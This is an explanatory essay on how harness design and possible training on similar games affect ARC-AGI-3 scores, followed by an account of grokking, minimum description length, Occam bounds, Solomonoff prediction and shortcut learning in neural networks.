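The same model can get very different scores with different software around it. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Model | Games | Plain or standard set-up | Other harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | TR87, one public game | 0.0 | 97.1 |
| Opus 4.6 | BP35, another public game | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | All public games | 13.3 | 38.3, with OpenAI's settings |
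| GPT-5.6 Sol | All public games | 13.3 | 95.4, with Schema |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private games | 62.7 | 99.9 |

The first two rows come from a harness that a team at Duke University built around Opus 4.6. The Decoder described the first game as known and the second as unfamiliar, and the foundation takes the contrast as proof that success with such a harness doesn't carry over to unseen games. But the foundation also says that the team worked on three games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and had no access to the rest at the time. Neither TR87 nor BP35 is on that list. If the list is complete, the harness carried over to one new game and failed completely on another, which means that transfer was patchy.

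How to interpret a harness score depends on what the harness supplies. At one extreme, the foundation has published a harness that gets 100 per cent on every public game by replaying human moves, in which case the model contributes nothing. OpenAI's settings are close to the other extreme. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company describes keeping the model's reasoning from one move to the next and summarising old material when the memory fills up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official set-up discarded the reasoning after every action. A chess player who had to leave the room after each move, and come back knowing only what was in his notes, would also play worse than he could. (The Decoder compares the resulting 38.3 per cent with Opus 5's 30.2, but the first figure is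 for the easier public games and the second for the semi-private ones.)

Schema is somewhere in the middle, because the researchers supply a method but the model has to discover the rules of each game. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the model write down the rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan its moves inside it. ARC Prize has not verified their self-reported scores, and they reran the games with low scores and kept the better result. These reruns can't explain much of such a large improvement, but the games were public, so anyone could have adjusted a harness to them.

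Chollet rules out harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3 or containing information about its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. Under this rule, Astra's 99.9 per cent is hard to dismiss, because the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories, neither of which gives it information about a game. With the Standard harness, which keeps only the notes the model writes, Astra's score rose from 38.6 per cent at medium reasoning effort to 62.7 per cent at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it was above 98 per cent at every effort level from medium upwards. Astra's lower scores with the Standard harness therefore seem to result mostly from lost memory rather than an inability to work out new games.

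Astra also did part of what Schema prescribes on its own. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned the games into logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. ARC Prize had predicted in its paper that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up inside the models.

### Training on similar games

A model that works without a specialised harness may still have been trained on similar games. ARC Prize worries about developers training on large numbers of imitation ARC-AGI-3 games, and it can't inspect their training data. Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the format became public. The Decoder points out that Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles, including examples of useful exploration and recovery from mistakes, though nobody has shown that it did. ARC Prize instead attributes the jump in performance to better reasoning, and describes how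 Opus 5 translated games into algebra, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do before.

Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, provides some independent evidence. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 there, but by far less than on ARC-AGI-3. The gains should have been about the same if Opus 5 had become much better at unfamiliar games in general. Its score of 43.4 was statistically level with those of Kimi K3 and Fable 5. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this is the pattern one would expect from training on the genre.

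Kamradt replied that one bad game may be an isolated setback, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite being far behind overall. That is a fair point about the single game, but it doesn't explain why the overall gain was so much smaller on Witness. The two benchmarks do use different scales, though, and a squared score can exaggerate progress, since a system that halves its moves on a level but still uses more than the baseline quadruples its score on that level.

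A model that has practised on similar games still has to adapt to a new one, because it must find out what the keys do. The semi-private games were new to Opus 5 and Astra unless they had leaked. The foundation calls that risk small but doesn't rule it out, because every test sends the games to the developer's servers. In Chollet's terms, the individual games were probably new to both the system and its developers, but the kind of game was familiar by the summer of 2026. The scores are therefore strong evidence that the best models can learn an unexplained grid game by playing it, and weaker evidence of how well they would do on tasks that nobody has had six months to prepare for.

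## How compression explains correct answers on unseen inputs

Addition modulo 113 is ordinary addition, except that 113 is subtracted from any sum of 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The numbers from 0 to 112 form 12,769 ordered pairs. Each answer is one of 113 possibilities and takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits, so a table of all the answers takes about 87,000 bits. The rule can be written in Python as (a+b)%113, which takes 80 bits at eight bits per character, including a line break to mark the end.

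Suppose a learner sees a random 30 per cent of the table, about 3,830 answers. If it finds the rule, it can fill in the 8,939 it hasn't seen. The i.i.d. assumption roughly holds here, and each number appears in dozens of training pairs, so only the combinations are new. Yet the learner can't succeed by copying the answer from a similar training pair. A training pair that shares a number with the test pair always has a different answer, unless it is the same pair in reverse order, and only 30 per cent of those reversed pairs are in the training data.

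### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small neural networks on tables of this kind. They replaced each number with an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 38 comes after 37. In one run, they trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. It got almost all the training questions right within 1,000 steps, but did no better than chance on the rest. Its accuracy on the rest barely moved until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect close to step one million, so a test at step 10,000 would have suggested ordinary overfitting. They named this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

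The delay grew quickly as the training data shrank. When training used around 25 to 30 per cent of a table of permutations, each percentage point removed added 40 to 50 per cent to the training time. At that rate, removing five points makes training five to eight times as long.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained it on 30 per cent of the table for addition modulo 113 and found that it did the sums by rotation. Picture the number 100 as a clock hand that has gone 100/113 of the way round. Turning it by another 50/113 takes it past the top and on to 37. The network does this with sines and cosines. For a frequency k, it turns a into the angle 2πka/113, adds the angles for a and b using the formulas taught in school trigonometry, and gives each candidate answer c the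 score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. With a single frequency, the runner-up would score 0.998, so a small error could change the answer. The network adds the scores for five frequencies, which all peak together only at the right answer.

The network's performance fell to chance when the researchers deleted the five frequencies from its output, but improved slightly when they deleted the other 95 per cent of frequencies. This is strong evidence that the network calculates its answers to unseen pairs rather than piecing them together from stored ones.

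The network began to build this method long before its accuracy on unseen pairs improved. It memorised the training answers in its first 1,400 passes through the data. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low, but deleting the five frequencies made its answers on training pairs increasingly worse, so it was already coming to depend on them. The memorised answers then faded, and by pass 14,000 the network got nearly all the unseen pairs right.

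### Description length

The *description length* of a rule or a dataset is the number of bits needed to write it down in a fixed language. *Compression* means finding a shorter description. A string of a million 1s has a short description, "print 1 a million times", but a random string of 0s and 1s usually has to be quoted in full. No algorithm can find the shortest description in general, but a compressed file and the program that unpacks it together describe the original, so their combined length is an upper limit on the length of the shortest description.

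The *minimum description length principle*, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, is to choose the model M that makes this total as small as possible:

bits to describe M + bits to describe the data with the help of M

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, point out that a lookup table achieves no compression. It leaves nothing about the data to describe, but only because the table itself is as long as the data. For the 3,830 training answers, the totals are:

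| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the answers, given the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26,100 | 26,100 |
| Lookup table | 26,100 | 0 | 26,100 |
| Python rule | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The principle also works when the data contain mistakes. Suppose ten of the training answers are misprints. We can still describe the data exactly by keeping the rule and adding a list of exceptions. Each exception takes about 12 bits to identify the misprinted answer and 7 bits to record it, so the total rises to about 270 bits, still a hundredth of the size of the table. In general, an extra bit in the model is worth adding only if it shortens the description of the data by more than one bit.

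### Why a short rule that fits is probably right

A rule that errs on 5 per cent of pairs has a 0.95^3830 chance, or about 1 in 10^85, of getting 3,830 random training pairs right. There are only about 2 × 10^24 possible texts of up to 80 bits, so the chance that even one such rule fits all the training answers is less than 1 in 10^60. An 80-bit rule that does fit them all is therefore practically certain to be right on more than 95 per cent of the table. The same reasoning fails for lookup tables, because there are about 10^26,000 ways to fill in the whole table and many wrong ones will agree with the training answers.

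The *Occam bound*, named after William of Ockham's advice to prefer simple explanations, makes this precise and allows for some training errors. If somebody fixes a rule before seeing the data, then by the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the rule's expected error exceeds its training error by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of examples. But a learner picks its rule after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to hold for every rule it might have picked.

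The solution is to divide a total permitted risk of failure, d, among all the rules, giving shorter rules larger shares. A rule of L bits gets the share d × 2^(−L). These shares add up to at most d provided that no rule's text is the beginning of another's, which is why the Python rule needed a line break at the end. To see why, imagine tossing a coin to write 0s and 1s until a complete rule appears. Each rule of L bits appears with probability 2^(−L), and only one rule can appear, so these probabilities add up to at most 1.

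Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to d × 2^(−L) and solving for ε gives the bound, which Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, state in essentially this form. With probability at least 1 − d, every rule satisfies

expected error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / 2n)

With 100,000 examples and d = 0.05, a rule of length L = 1,000 bits gives a bound about 0.06 above the training error. A rule of 100,000 bits gives a bound about 0.59 above it, which is useless for a yes-or-no task because a coin toss is wrong only half the time. Storing a yes or no for each of the 100,000 examples takes 100,000 bits, so the bound is useless for a learner that memorises the answers, however many examples it memorises.

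For addition modulo 113, the 80-bit rule adds 0.087, so the bound guarantees that the rule is wrong on at most 8.7 per cent of pairs. The rule is in fact never wrong, so the bound is valid but loose. A table of the training answers adds 1.54, which gives no guarantee because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

### Rules singled out in advance

This proof does not depend on simplicity. It works for any way of dividing up the risk, as long as somebody settles the shares before seeing the data. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives a version with ln(1/P(h)) in place of L ln 2, where P(h) is the probability assigned to rule h in advance. Suppose someone writes out a table of 12,769 random answers and assigns it a probability of one half. If the table then fitted the data, its bound would be the same as for a one-bit rule. Critics can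 therefore say that the bound favours any rule singled out in advance, simple or not.

They are right about the mathematics, and the Occam bound doesn't prove that simple rules are true more often than complicated ones. But the crank's table has about 1 chance in 10^7,863 of matching the training answers, so he would almost certainly never be able to use his guarantee. Singling out a rule helps only if the rule has a realistic chance of fitting. Short rules in ordinary languages have turned out to fit a great many things. The bound is useful because of this fact about the world, but it doesn't explain it.

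Probabilities sum to 1, so at most a thousand rules can each have a probability of 1/1,000 or more. To get guarantees for unseen problems, a learner must therefore give high probabilities to rules that are useful for many problems, and it may learn from earlier problems which rules those are. For example, a diagnostic rule that would take thousands of bits to explain from scratch may be short for someone who already knows anatomy. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that standard bounds often guarantee nothing for large language models, and that better-informed probabilities can tighten them.

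### The choice of language

The rule for addition modulo 113 is short in Python partly because Python has a symbol for the remainder after division. In a language without one, the programmer would have to write out the subtraction. Someone could even invent a language in which a single character stands for the crank's random table.

Legg and Hutter's reply to the same objection also applies here. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of an interpreter written in one language that runs programs written in the other. This argument gives the crank's language little support, because an interpreter for it written in Python would have to contain the table and take up about 87,000 bits.

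The choice between reasonable languages matters less as the data grow, but it can still matter considerably for small datasets. If an interpreter from one language to the other takes 1,000 bits, it raises the penalty for the 80-bit rule from 0.017 to 0.061 with 100,000 examples, but from 0.087 to 0.31 with 3,830. The bound is valid in either language as long as the analyst chooses the language before seeing the data, because someone who invents a language afterwards can make any rule look short.

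### The no-free-lunch theorem

The training answers don't logically determine the rest of the table, because all 113^8,939 ways of filling in the missing answers agree with the training data. Whatever answer a learner gives for an unseen pair, it is correct in exactly one in 113 of these completed tables. Averaged over all of them, every learner therefore gets 0.9 per cent of the unseen answers right, whether it has found the rule for addition or guesses at random. This is the no-free-lunch theorem again, applied to learning instead of optimisation.

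The theorem is correct, but its average gives every table the same weight, and nearly all tables are random. Fewer than one in 1,000 has a description even ten bits shorter than the table, because there are too few short descriptions. In *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning*, Franz (2015) cites a proof that predictable sequences are about as rare as compressible ones. The theorem is therefore mostly about cases with no pattern to find, which people seldom try to learn.

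The Occam bound is consistent with the theorem because it holds for random tables too. No short rule will fit a random table, so the bound guarantees nothing there. It implies only that when a short rule does fit many examples, luck is a poor explanation for the fit, and it doesn't assume that the world is simple. The theorem does show that a learner must prefer some completions to others, because one that treated all 113^8,939 alike would have no reason to choose any answer.

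### Prediction as compression

A language model doesn't state a rule. It assigns probabilities to the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. These probabilities also determine a description length. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the approximate length of a text under a model p as

Σ −log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over all tokens xᵢ

A token's ideal code length is one bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, and ten bits if the probability was 1/1,024. *Arithmetic coding* compresses a text to very nearly the sum of these lengths. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1, and each token narrows the interval to a fraction of its width equal to the token's probability. The compressed file is a number inside the final interval. A text with a probability of one in a million leaves an interval a millionth wide, and it takes about 20 bits to specify a number that precisely.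 The receiver runs the same model and recovers the tokens from the number.

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out that this length equals the cross-entropy loss that developers minimise when they train a language model. Training a model to predict text therefore trains it to compress text. One can also turn a compressor into a predictor by giving higher probabilities to continuations that add fewer bits to the file.

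With blind guessing, each answer in the modular table takes 6.8 bits to encode. With a network that has found the rule, any answer takes almost no bits, whether seen or unseen. With a network that has only memorised, the training answers also take almost no bits, but an unseen answer takes more than 6.8 if the network is confidently wrong. This fits the results of Power and colleagues, in which the loss on unseen answers rose for most of the wait before it fell.

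The connection between prediction and compression goes back to Claude Shannon's 1948 work on information theory. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) tested it by comparing the large language models Chinchilla and Llama 2 with the standard compression programs gzip and LZMA2, on data that included photographs and recorded speech. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* credits the 2023 paper with showing that language models are general-purpose compressors.

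However, the compressed files in such tests don't include the model, and the minimum description length principle requires counting the model's size. The version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters takes up 26 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

*Prequential coding* avoids sending the parameters. Sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender compresses the first batch of data with the untrained network and sends it, and both sides train on it. The sender then compresses the second batch with the slightly better network, and so on. At the end the receiver has both the data and the trained network. The total number of bits sent is the area under the training loss curve, regardless of how many parameters the network has.

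### Bounds for large language models

The Occam bound requires independent examples, and the words of a text are not independent. One could count whole documents as the examples, but Finzi and colleagues note that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. A meaningful guarantee would then require compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which makes it perform much worse.

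Finzi and colleagues instead keep each context as it is in the training text and ask how well the model would predict if chance had produced a different next token. In their typical case, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the model is trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and each parameter is compressed to 3 bits. The training loss is about 2.9 bits per token and the bound adds about 2.6, so the guaranteed loss is at most about 5.5 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for blind guessing. On Pythia, a family of open models, the guarantee improved with model size.

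This guarantee covers only new continuations of contexts that appear in the training text. Finzi and colleagues find it intuitive that success on these continuations should carry over to whole new texts, but they acknowledge that this step needs more work. They also say that their argument doesn't explain why the models contain so little information.

Qiu and colleagues found a much shorter way to describe trained networks than prequential coding, which uses extra bits to transmit the exact training data, including everything random in them. In their method, a "student" network generates pieces of text and a "teacher" network, trained on real data, selects which one the student trains on next. The description records only these selections, because anyone with the untrained student and the same random numbers can use them to repeat the training and get the same trained student. If the two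 networks assign similar probabilities to text, almost any piece will do, so each selection takes almost no bits to record.

For models with 20 training tokens per parameter, this takes roughly one bit per parameter. The resulting bounds are better than those from compressing the parameters to 4 bits each, even assuming that this compression does no harm. Larger models also needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss, across a hundredfold range of parameter counts. A model's size on disk is therefore a poor measure of how complicated its behaviour is. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the larger models' advantage comes from the extra compute the method uses on them.

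The description is of the student, which only approximates the teacher, so the guarantee doesn't apply to an ordinarily trained model. The method also can't detect everything that matters for generalisation. When Qiu and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass and then got worse, as one would expect if the model had started to memorise. But the description grows with every training step, even if the network later discards what it memorised, so the method would miss that stage of grokking.

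Another way to get a short description is to replace the model with a simpler stand-in. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) uses rules built from a limited pool of concepts, so most of the description specifies which concepts the rule needs. Picking 100 concepts out of 10,000 takes about 800 bits. The bound adds a penalty for the difference between the stand-in and the real model, so it is useful only if a few concepts capture most of what the model does.

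### Whether networks prefer simple rules

The bound explains why a short rule that fits will work on unseen inputs, but not why a network would find one. Nanda and colleagues attribute the network's success in finding one to *weight decay*, a common training technique that shrinks every parameter a little at each step. A parameter stays large only if its size helps reduce the loss. The rotation method needs smaller parameters than the memorised answers do, so weight decay gradually favours it. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or some other form of *regularisation*, a general term for methods that discourage complicated solutions. Power and colleagues' million-step run used no weight decay, but it used small random batches, whose noise may have had a similar effect.

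*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a related account by Varma and colleagues, in which training favours the more efficient of two mechanisms, one that memorises and one that generalises. The amount of data should matter because each further training answer adds 6.8 bits to the memorised list, while the rule stays the same length. If a network needed 10,000 bits to encode the rule, memorising would take fewer bits than the rule below about 1,500 examples and more above that. Varma and colleagues predicted and then confirmed that a network that has grokked can lose the ability to generalise if it is trained further on too little data (*ungrokking*).

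DeMoss and colleagues measured the complexity of networks during grokking. They rounded off each network's parameters and simplified its layers as far as they could without changing the loss much, then compressed the result with an ordinary compression program. In networks with regularisation, the compressed size rose during memorisation and fell as the network generalised. Networks without regularisation never generalised, and their compressed size stayed high. Without the rounding, the compressed size hardly changed, because most of a raw network is random detail left over from its starting point and training. *Grokking as Compression* (2023) found a similar fall using a different measure of complexity, on tasks that included addition modulo 31.

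Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, saw the same pattern in a far larger network of 48 layers. While the network was memorising, the parts that affected its answers were scattered across all the layers. By the end, the researchers could skip the attention components of 16 middle layers with almost no effect on accuracy. They conclude that grokking results from the network simplifying itself. But in Nanda and colleagues' experiment, the rotation method formed while the memorised answers were still there, so some of the simplification may be a consequence of finding the rule rather than its cause.

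Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, observed grokking outside neural networks, in linear regression and other standard statistical methods. They suggest that it may occur wherever both error and complexity guide the search for a solution. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on arithmetic. They trace it to the overall size of the parameters. How strongly a network prefers simple rules therefore depends on how its developers initialise and train it.

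DeMoss and colleagues also calculated an Occam bound for their networks, but it guaranteed nothing for any of them. They trained the addition network on 20 per cent of the table, or about 2,550 answers. With that many examples, the bound can guarantee better than blind guessing only if the network's description is shorter than about 7,200 bits, and the network has roughly 200,000 parameters. The bound does give a guarantee for the 80-bit rule, but nobody has yet compressed the network that implements the rule far enough to get a guarantee for the network itself.

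Simplicity for a network can also differ from simplicity in Python. The networks see only arbitrary symbols, so division modulo 97 without the zeros is the same task to them as subtraction modulo 96. Power and colleagues found that division took about as much data to learn as subtraction, although most people would find it harder. Their networks never learned x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even from 95 per cent of the table, although in Python that rule is only nine characters longer than the one for addition.

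## Whether compression is enough outside the training distribution

The Occam bound covers only new draws from the training distribution. A short rule that fits the training data can therefore be almost certain to work on more data from that distribution and still fail when the distribution changes. *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning* (2021) describes the restriction to the training distribution as typical of twentieth-century learning theory.

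### Cows on grass and cows on beaches

Shortcuts are the main reason for such failures. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* cites an example from Beery and colleagues in which an image classifier failed to recognise cows on a beach because it had learned to rely on backgrounds such as grassy fields.

Suppose a training set contains 100,000 photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. Two rules classify all of them correctly. One labels the animal a cow if the background is green and a camel otherwise, and takes 100 bits to write down. The other uses the shapes of the two animals and takes 5,000 bits. At 95 per cent confidence, the Occam bound guarantees that the background rule errs on at most 1.9 per cent of further photographs from the same source, and the shape rule on at most 13.2 per cent. Neither guarantee covers photographs from other sources, such as pictures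 of cows on beaches. The minimum description length principle selects the background rule because it is shorter, and that rule misclassifies every cow on a beach as a camel.

Nothing in the photographs shows that the background rule is the wrong choice. If someone had collected them to teach a program to tell pasture from desert, that rule would be right and relying on the animals' shapes would be the shortcut.

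More photographs of the same kind don't help either, because the background rule fits a million of them as well as it fits 100,000. Exceptions to the rule do help. Suppose one animal in a thousand stands on the wrong background. Then 100,000 photographs include 100 exceptions, each of which takes about 17 bits to identify, so the background rule and its list of exceptions take about 1,800 bits, still fewer than the shape rule. A million photographs include 1,000 exceptions at about 20 bits each, so the list alone takes 20,000 bits. The shape rule is now the shorter description, and a learner that compresses well will switch to it.

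Compression can remove a shortcut only if the training data contain enough cases where the shortcut fails. The number of cases needed depends on how much longer the better rule is than the shortcut.

### A predictor that doesn't need the i.i.d. assumption

There is a form of compression whose guarantee survives a change in the data. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor for sequences of symbols, such as 0s and 1s, that considers every process a computer could simulate. Each process ρ starts with the weight 2^(−K(ρ)), where K(ρ) is the length in bits of its shortest description. These are the weights that Legg and Hutter later used for environments. The predictor assigns a sequence x the probability

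M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ρ)) × ρ(x), summed over every computable process ρ

To predict the next symbol, it averages the predictions of all the processes. After seeing the symbol, it lowers the weight of each process that gave the symbol a low probability and drops those that gave it zero probability.

Hutter (2000), in *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction*, gives a bound that Solomonoff proved in 1978. Let μ be the process that really produces the sequence. At each step t, let dₜ be the difference between the probability that M gives to a 1 and the probability that μ gives to it. Then

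E[d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …] ≤ K(μ) × ln 2 / 2

The proof starts from the sum that defines M, which includes the true process μ, so M(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x). Compressing a sequence with M therefore takes at most K(μ) bits more than compressing it with μ, however long the sequence is. Each time the predictions of M and μ differ by d, the expected code length grows by at least 2d²/ln 2 bits, so the expected total of the squared differences can't exceed K(μ) × ln 2 / 2.

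If the true process takes 1,000 bits to describe, the Solomonoff predictor's total expected squared error is at most 347. Its probabilities can therefore be off by 0.1 or more at most about 34,700 times on average, even if the sequence never ends. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* states that the predictor makes only a finite number of errors when the true process is deterministic.

None of this requires the symbols to be independent or their distribution to stay the same. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) says that the only assumption is that the sequence comes from some computable probability distribution, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this a very weak assumption. But nobody can run the predictor, because no algorithm can compute K in general.

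### What happens when the rule changes

A bound on the total error does not limit when the errors occur. For example, a sequence might consist of 0s up to step 738,215 and 1s from then on, with no earlier sign of the change. If "0s forever" takes 10 bits to describe and the true process takes 40, their original weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−40). Both descriptions predict every symbol correctly until the change, so they keep these weights. A predictor with only these two candidates would then give the first 1 a probability of about 2^(−30), or one in a billion.

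The true process gives that 1 a probability of 1, so the squared error at this step is almost exactly 1, the largest it can be. This is well within the bound, which allows a total of up to 13.9 for 40 bits. In code length, learning that the sequence consists of 0s takes about 10 bits, and the unexpected 1 takes another 30. The predictor then recovers quickly, since the 1 has refuted "0s forever", although its predictions may remain uncertain for a few steps about whether the 0s will return.

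A cleverer predictor could not have avoided the mistake, because nothing earlier in the sequence indicated the change. A predictor that expected a change at step 738,215 would have been wrong about the many equally simple sequences that change at other steps. *Universal Learning Theory* notes that for most processes, on the order of K errors are unavoidable. Each additional unannounced change makes the true process longer to describe, which raises K and therefore the bound.

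The guarantee limits only the total number of errors, so it is most useful where mistakes do little harm and feedback is immediate. Solomonoff's predictor, given a stream of labelled photographs, would probably also learn to identify cows by their background and get the first cow on a beach wrong, but it would soon correct itself. A network with frozen parameters would repeat the error on every such cow. The Swedish Crusoe who comes home after the switch to driving on the right could be killed by his first error, in which case a limit on his total errors would be of little use to him.

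Acting on predictions causes a further problem. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, but an agent wrongly convinced that a door is dangerous will never open it and discover its mistake. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) cites a result by Jan Leike on AIXI, the theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's predictor to choose its actions. AIXI is optimal only if the examiner measures complexity in the same programming language as AIXI does. Changing the language adds a limited number of errors in pure prediction, but there is no such limit for an agent, which led Leike to call claims about AIXI's performance "entirely subjective".

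### New combinations of known parts

The most common way to succeed on an unfamiliar case is to recombine familiar parts. Success on such new combinations is called *compositional generalisation*.

Compression can be enough in a case like the following. A café sells ten main courses and ten drinks, which makes a hundred possible meals, and its receipts show only the total. If a burger with tea costs 9 pounds, a burger with coffee 10 and a salad with tea 8, then a salad with coffee must cost 9, even if nobody has ordered it. Nineteen well-chosen receipts are enough to work out all hundred totals.

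The receipts have to link the items, though. Suppose the café sells five of the main courses and five of the drinks only at lunch, and the rest only in the evening. Even all fifty possible receipts don't determine the price of a lunch dish with an evening drink, because nothing connects the two menus. The calculation also fails if the café discounts certain pairs. Recombination therefore requires that every part occurs in the training data, that the parts occur in enough different combinations for a learner to separate their contributions, and that they combine by the same rule as in the new case.

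SCAN, a dataset that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018, became the standard test of this ability. It pairs simple commands with sequences of actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. When Lake and Baroni split the commands at random into training and test sets, the networks of the time got nearly all the test commands right. In another split, the training data included many combinations with other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run and look", but "jump" appeared only on its own. The best network got about 1 per cent of the new commands with "jump" right. When the test commands required longer sequences of actions than any in training, the best accuracy was about 20 per cent.

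Later models have overcome these failures. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues prompted an OpenAI language model to break each command into shorter ones and solve them in order. With 14 worked examples, it got at least 99 per cent right on every split. But this was no longer the same test, because SCAN had been public for years and the model had certainly met the word "jump" in other sentences. In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a network on a stream of small artificial tasks in which the words kept changing their meanings, and it then mastered the "jump" split. These tasks gave the network constant practice in putting a newly learned word into familiar patterns, whereas the original training data gave a network little reason to treat "jump" like "walk".

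### Rules that survive when another rule is broken

Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, studied a more extreme case, in which the test input breaks a rule that every training example obeyed. They trained small models on artificial languages that each combine two rules. In one language, every string has as many a's as b's, and all the a's come before the b's. They gave a model the beginning of a string that already breaks the second rule, such as bbaab. They call it *rule extrapolation* if the model still satisfies the first rule, in this case by adding one more a.

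Such a prompt lies outside the support of the training distribution, since no string in the language begins with b. The researchers compared five kinds of network on six languages and found that none did best on all six. The Transformer, the design behind most large language models, did best on the four more complex languages, including the one with equal numbers of a's and b's. It did badly on the two simplest, where an older design, the LSTM, did well.

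In one of the simple languages, every string starts with b and contains an even number of a's. When the prompt started with a instead, the LSTM still produced an even number of a's 86 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the Transformer and 50 per cent for guessing. The Transformer managed only 39 per cent on ordinary prompts. It had not learned to count a's reliably, so its failure here is weak evidence about extrapolation. All the figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported the highest accuracy each model reached.

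It isn't obvious that there is a right way to continue bbaab, because a model that produced gibberish after any violation would fit the training data just as well. Mészáros and colleagues therefore propose a theory, based on Solomonoff's weights, in which an ideal reasoner continues with the simplest rules consistent with its training. They also found signs of a simplicity bias in a Transformer, which learned the easier of the two rules before it learned the whole language.

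This standard is reasonable, but it depends on how one divides the language into rules, and the researchers acknowledge that several divisions are possible. Someone who described the same strings as "write some a's, then the same number of b's" would have a single rule, and bbaab would break it no matter what came next. As with the photographs, the training data determine behaviour on familiar inputs, while behaviour on unfamiliar ones depends on which description is preferred.

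### More varied data and the rule behind the words

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) tested whether the variety of the training data determines which description a network learns. Each prompt contains one example of a pattern and the start of a second example. After "fig lamp fig, cup moon", the right continuation is "cup", because the first word repeats. After "fig lamp lamp, cup moon", it is "moon". The real prompts used arbitrary symbols instead of words.

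The researchers then created a shortcut. In the most extreme version, half of the words (like "fig" and "cup") appeared only in the first role during training, and the other half (like "lamp" and "moon") only in the second. A network could then solve every training prompt without comparing any words, by learning which group each word belonged to. If the third word was from the first group, the answer was the fourth word, and otherwise it was the fifth. For the test, Li and Webb swapped the two groups, so this method always gave the wrong answer.

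All the networks did almost perfectly on new prompts that kept words in their training roles. With a vocabulary of 100 words, the networks trained with the shortcut failed on the swapped prompts. Those trained with larger vocabularies passed, even though every test word was in a role it had never had in training.

Description length may explain this. Remembering which of two groups each word belongs to takes one bit per word, so the shortcut takes 100 bits with 100 words and 10,000 bits with 10,000 words. The real rule, which is to compare the third word with the first two, is equally long for any vocabulary, so it is shorter than the shortcut when the vocabulary is large enough. Nobody measured the length of either rule inside these networks, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

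Li and Webb also examined the networks' internal activity. At the third word, they replaced the activity encoding one pattern with the activity encoding the other, leaving the words unchanged. If a network represents the pattern separately from the words, its answer should flip to the one the other pattern requires. After two million training prompts, the answer flipped 0 per cent of the time with a vocabulary of 50 words, 5 per cent with 100 and nearly always with 500 or more. With 100 words, training on ten patterns instead of two raised the rate from 5 to 95 per cent. The networks with small vocabularies also reached high rates if training continued long after their accuracy had levelled off, much as in grokking.

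Ordinary test scores would not have shown any of this. As Li and Webb tied more of the words to a single role, the flip rate fell from 98 per cent to almost zero, while accuracy on new prompts similar to those in training stayed near its maximum.

The network's design mattered much less than the data. When the vocabulary was large, even a plain network without a Transformer's attention mechanism learned the pattern and passed the swapped test, though it needed about twice as many training steps.

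These are small networks doing a very simple task, and Li and Webb reproduced only some of the mechanisms found in large language models. Within those limits, the result is good evidence that a network can succeed outside the support of its training distribution. It also fits the café's conditions, in which the words were familiar, the pattern worked as before, and only the pairing of word and role was new.

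### Features that stay predictive across environments

Researchers have also tried to train networks to rely on stable features. They use data from several environments, such as hospitals or regions, and penalise the network for relying on features whose usefulness varies between environments.

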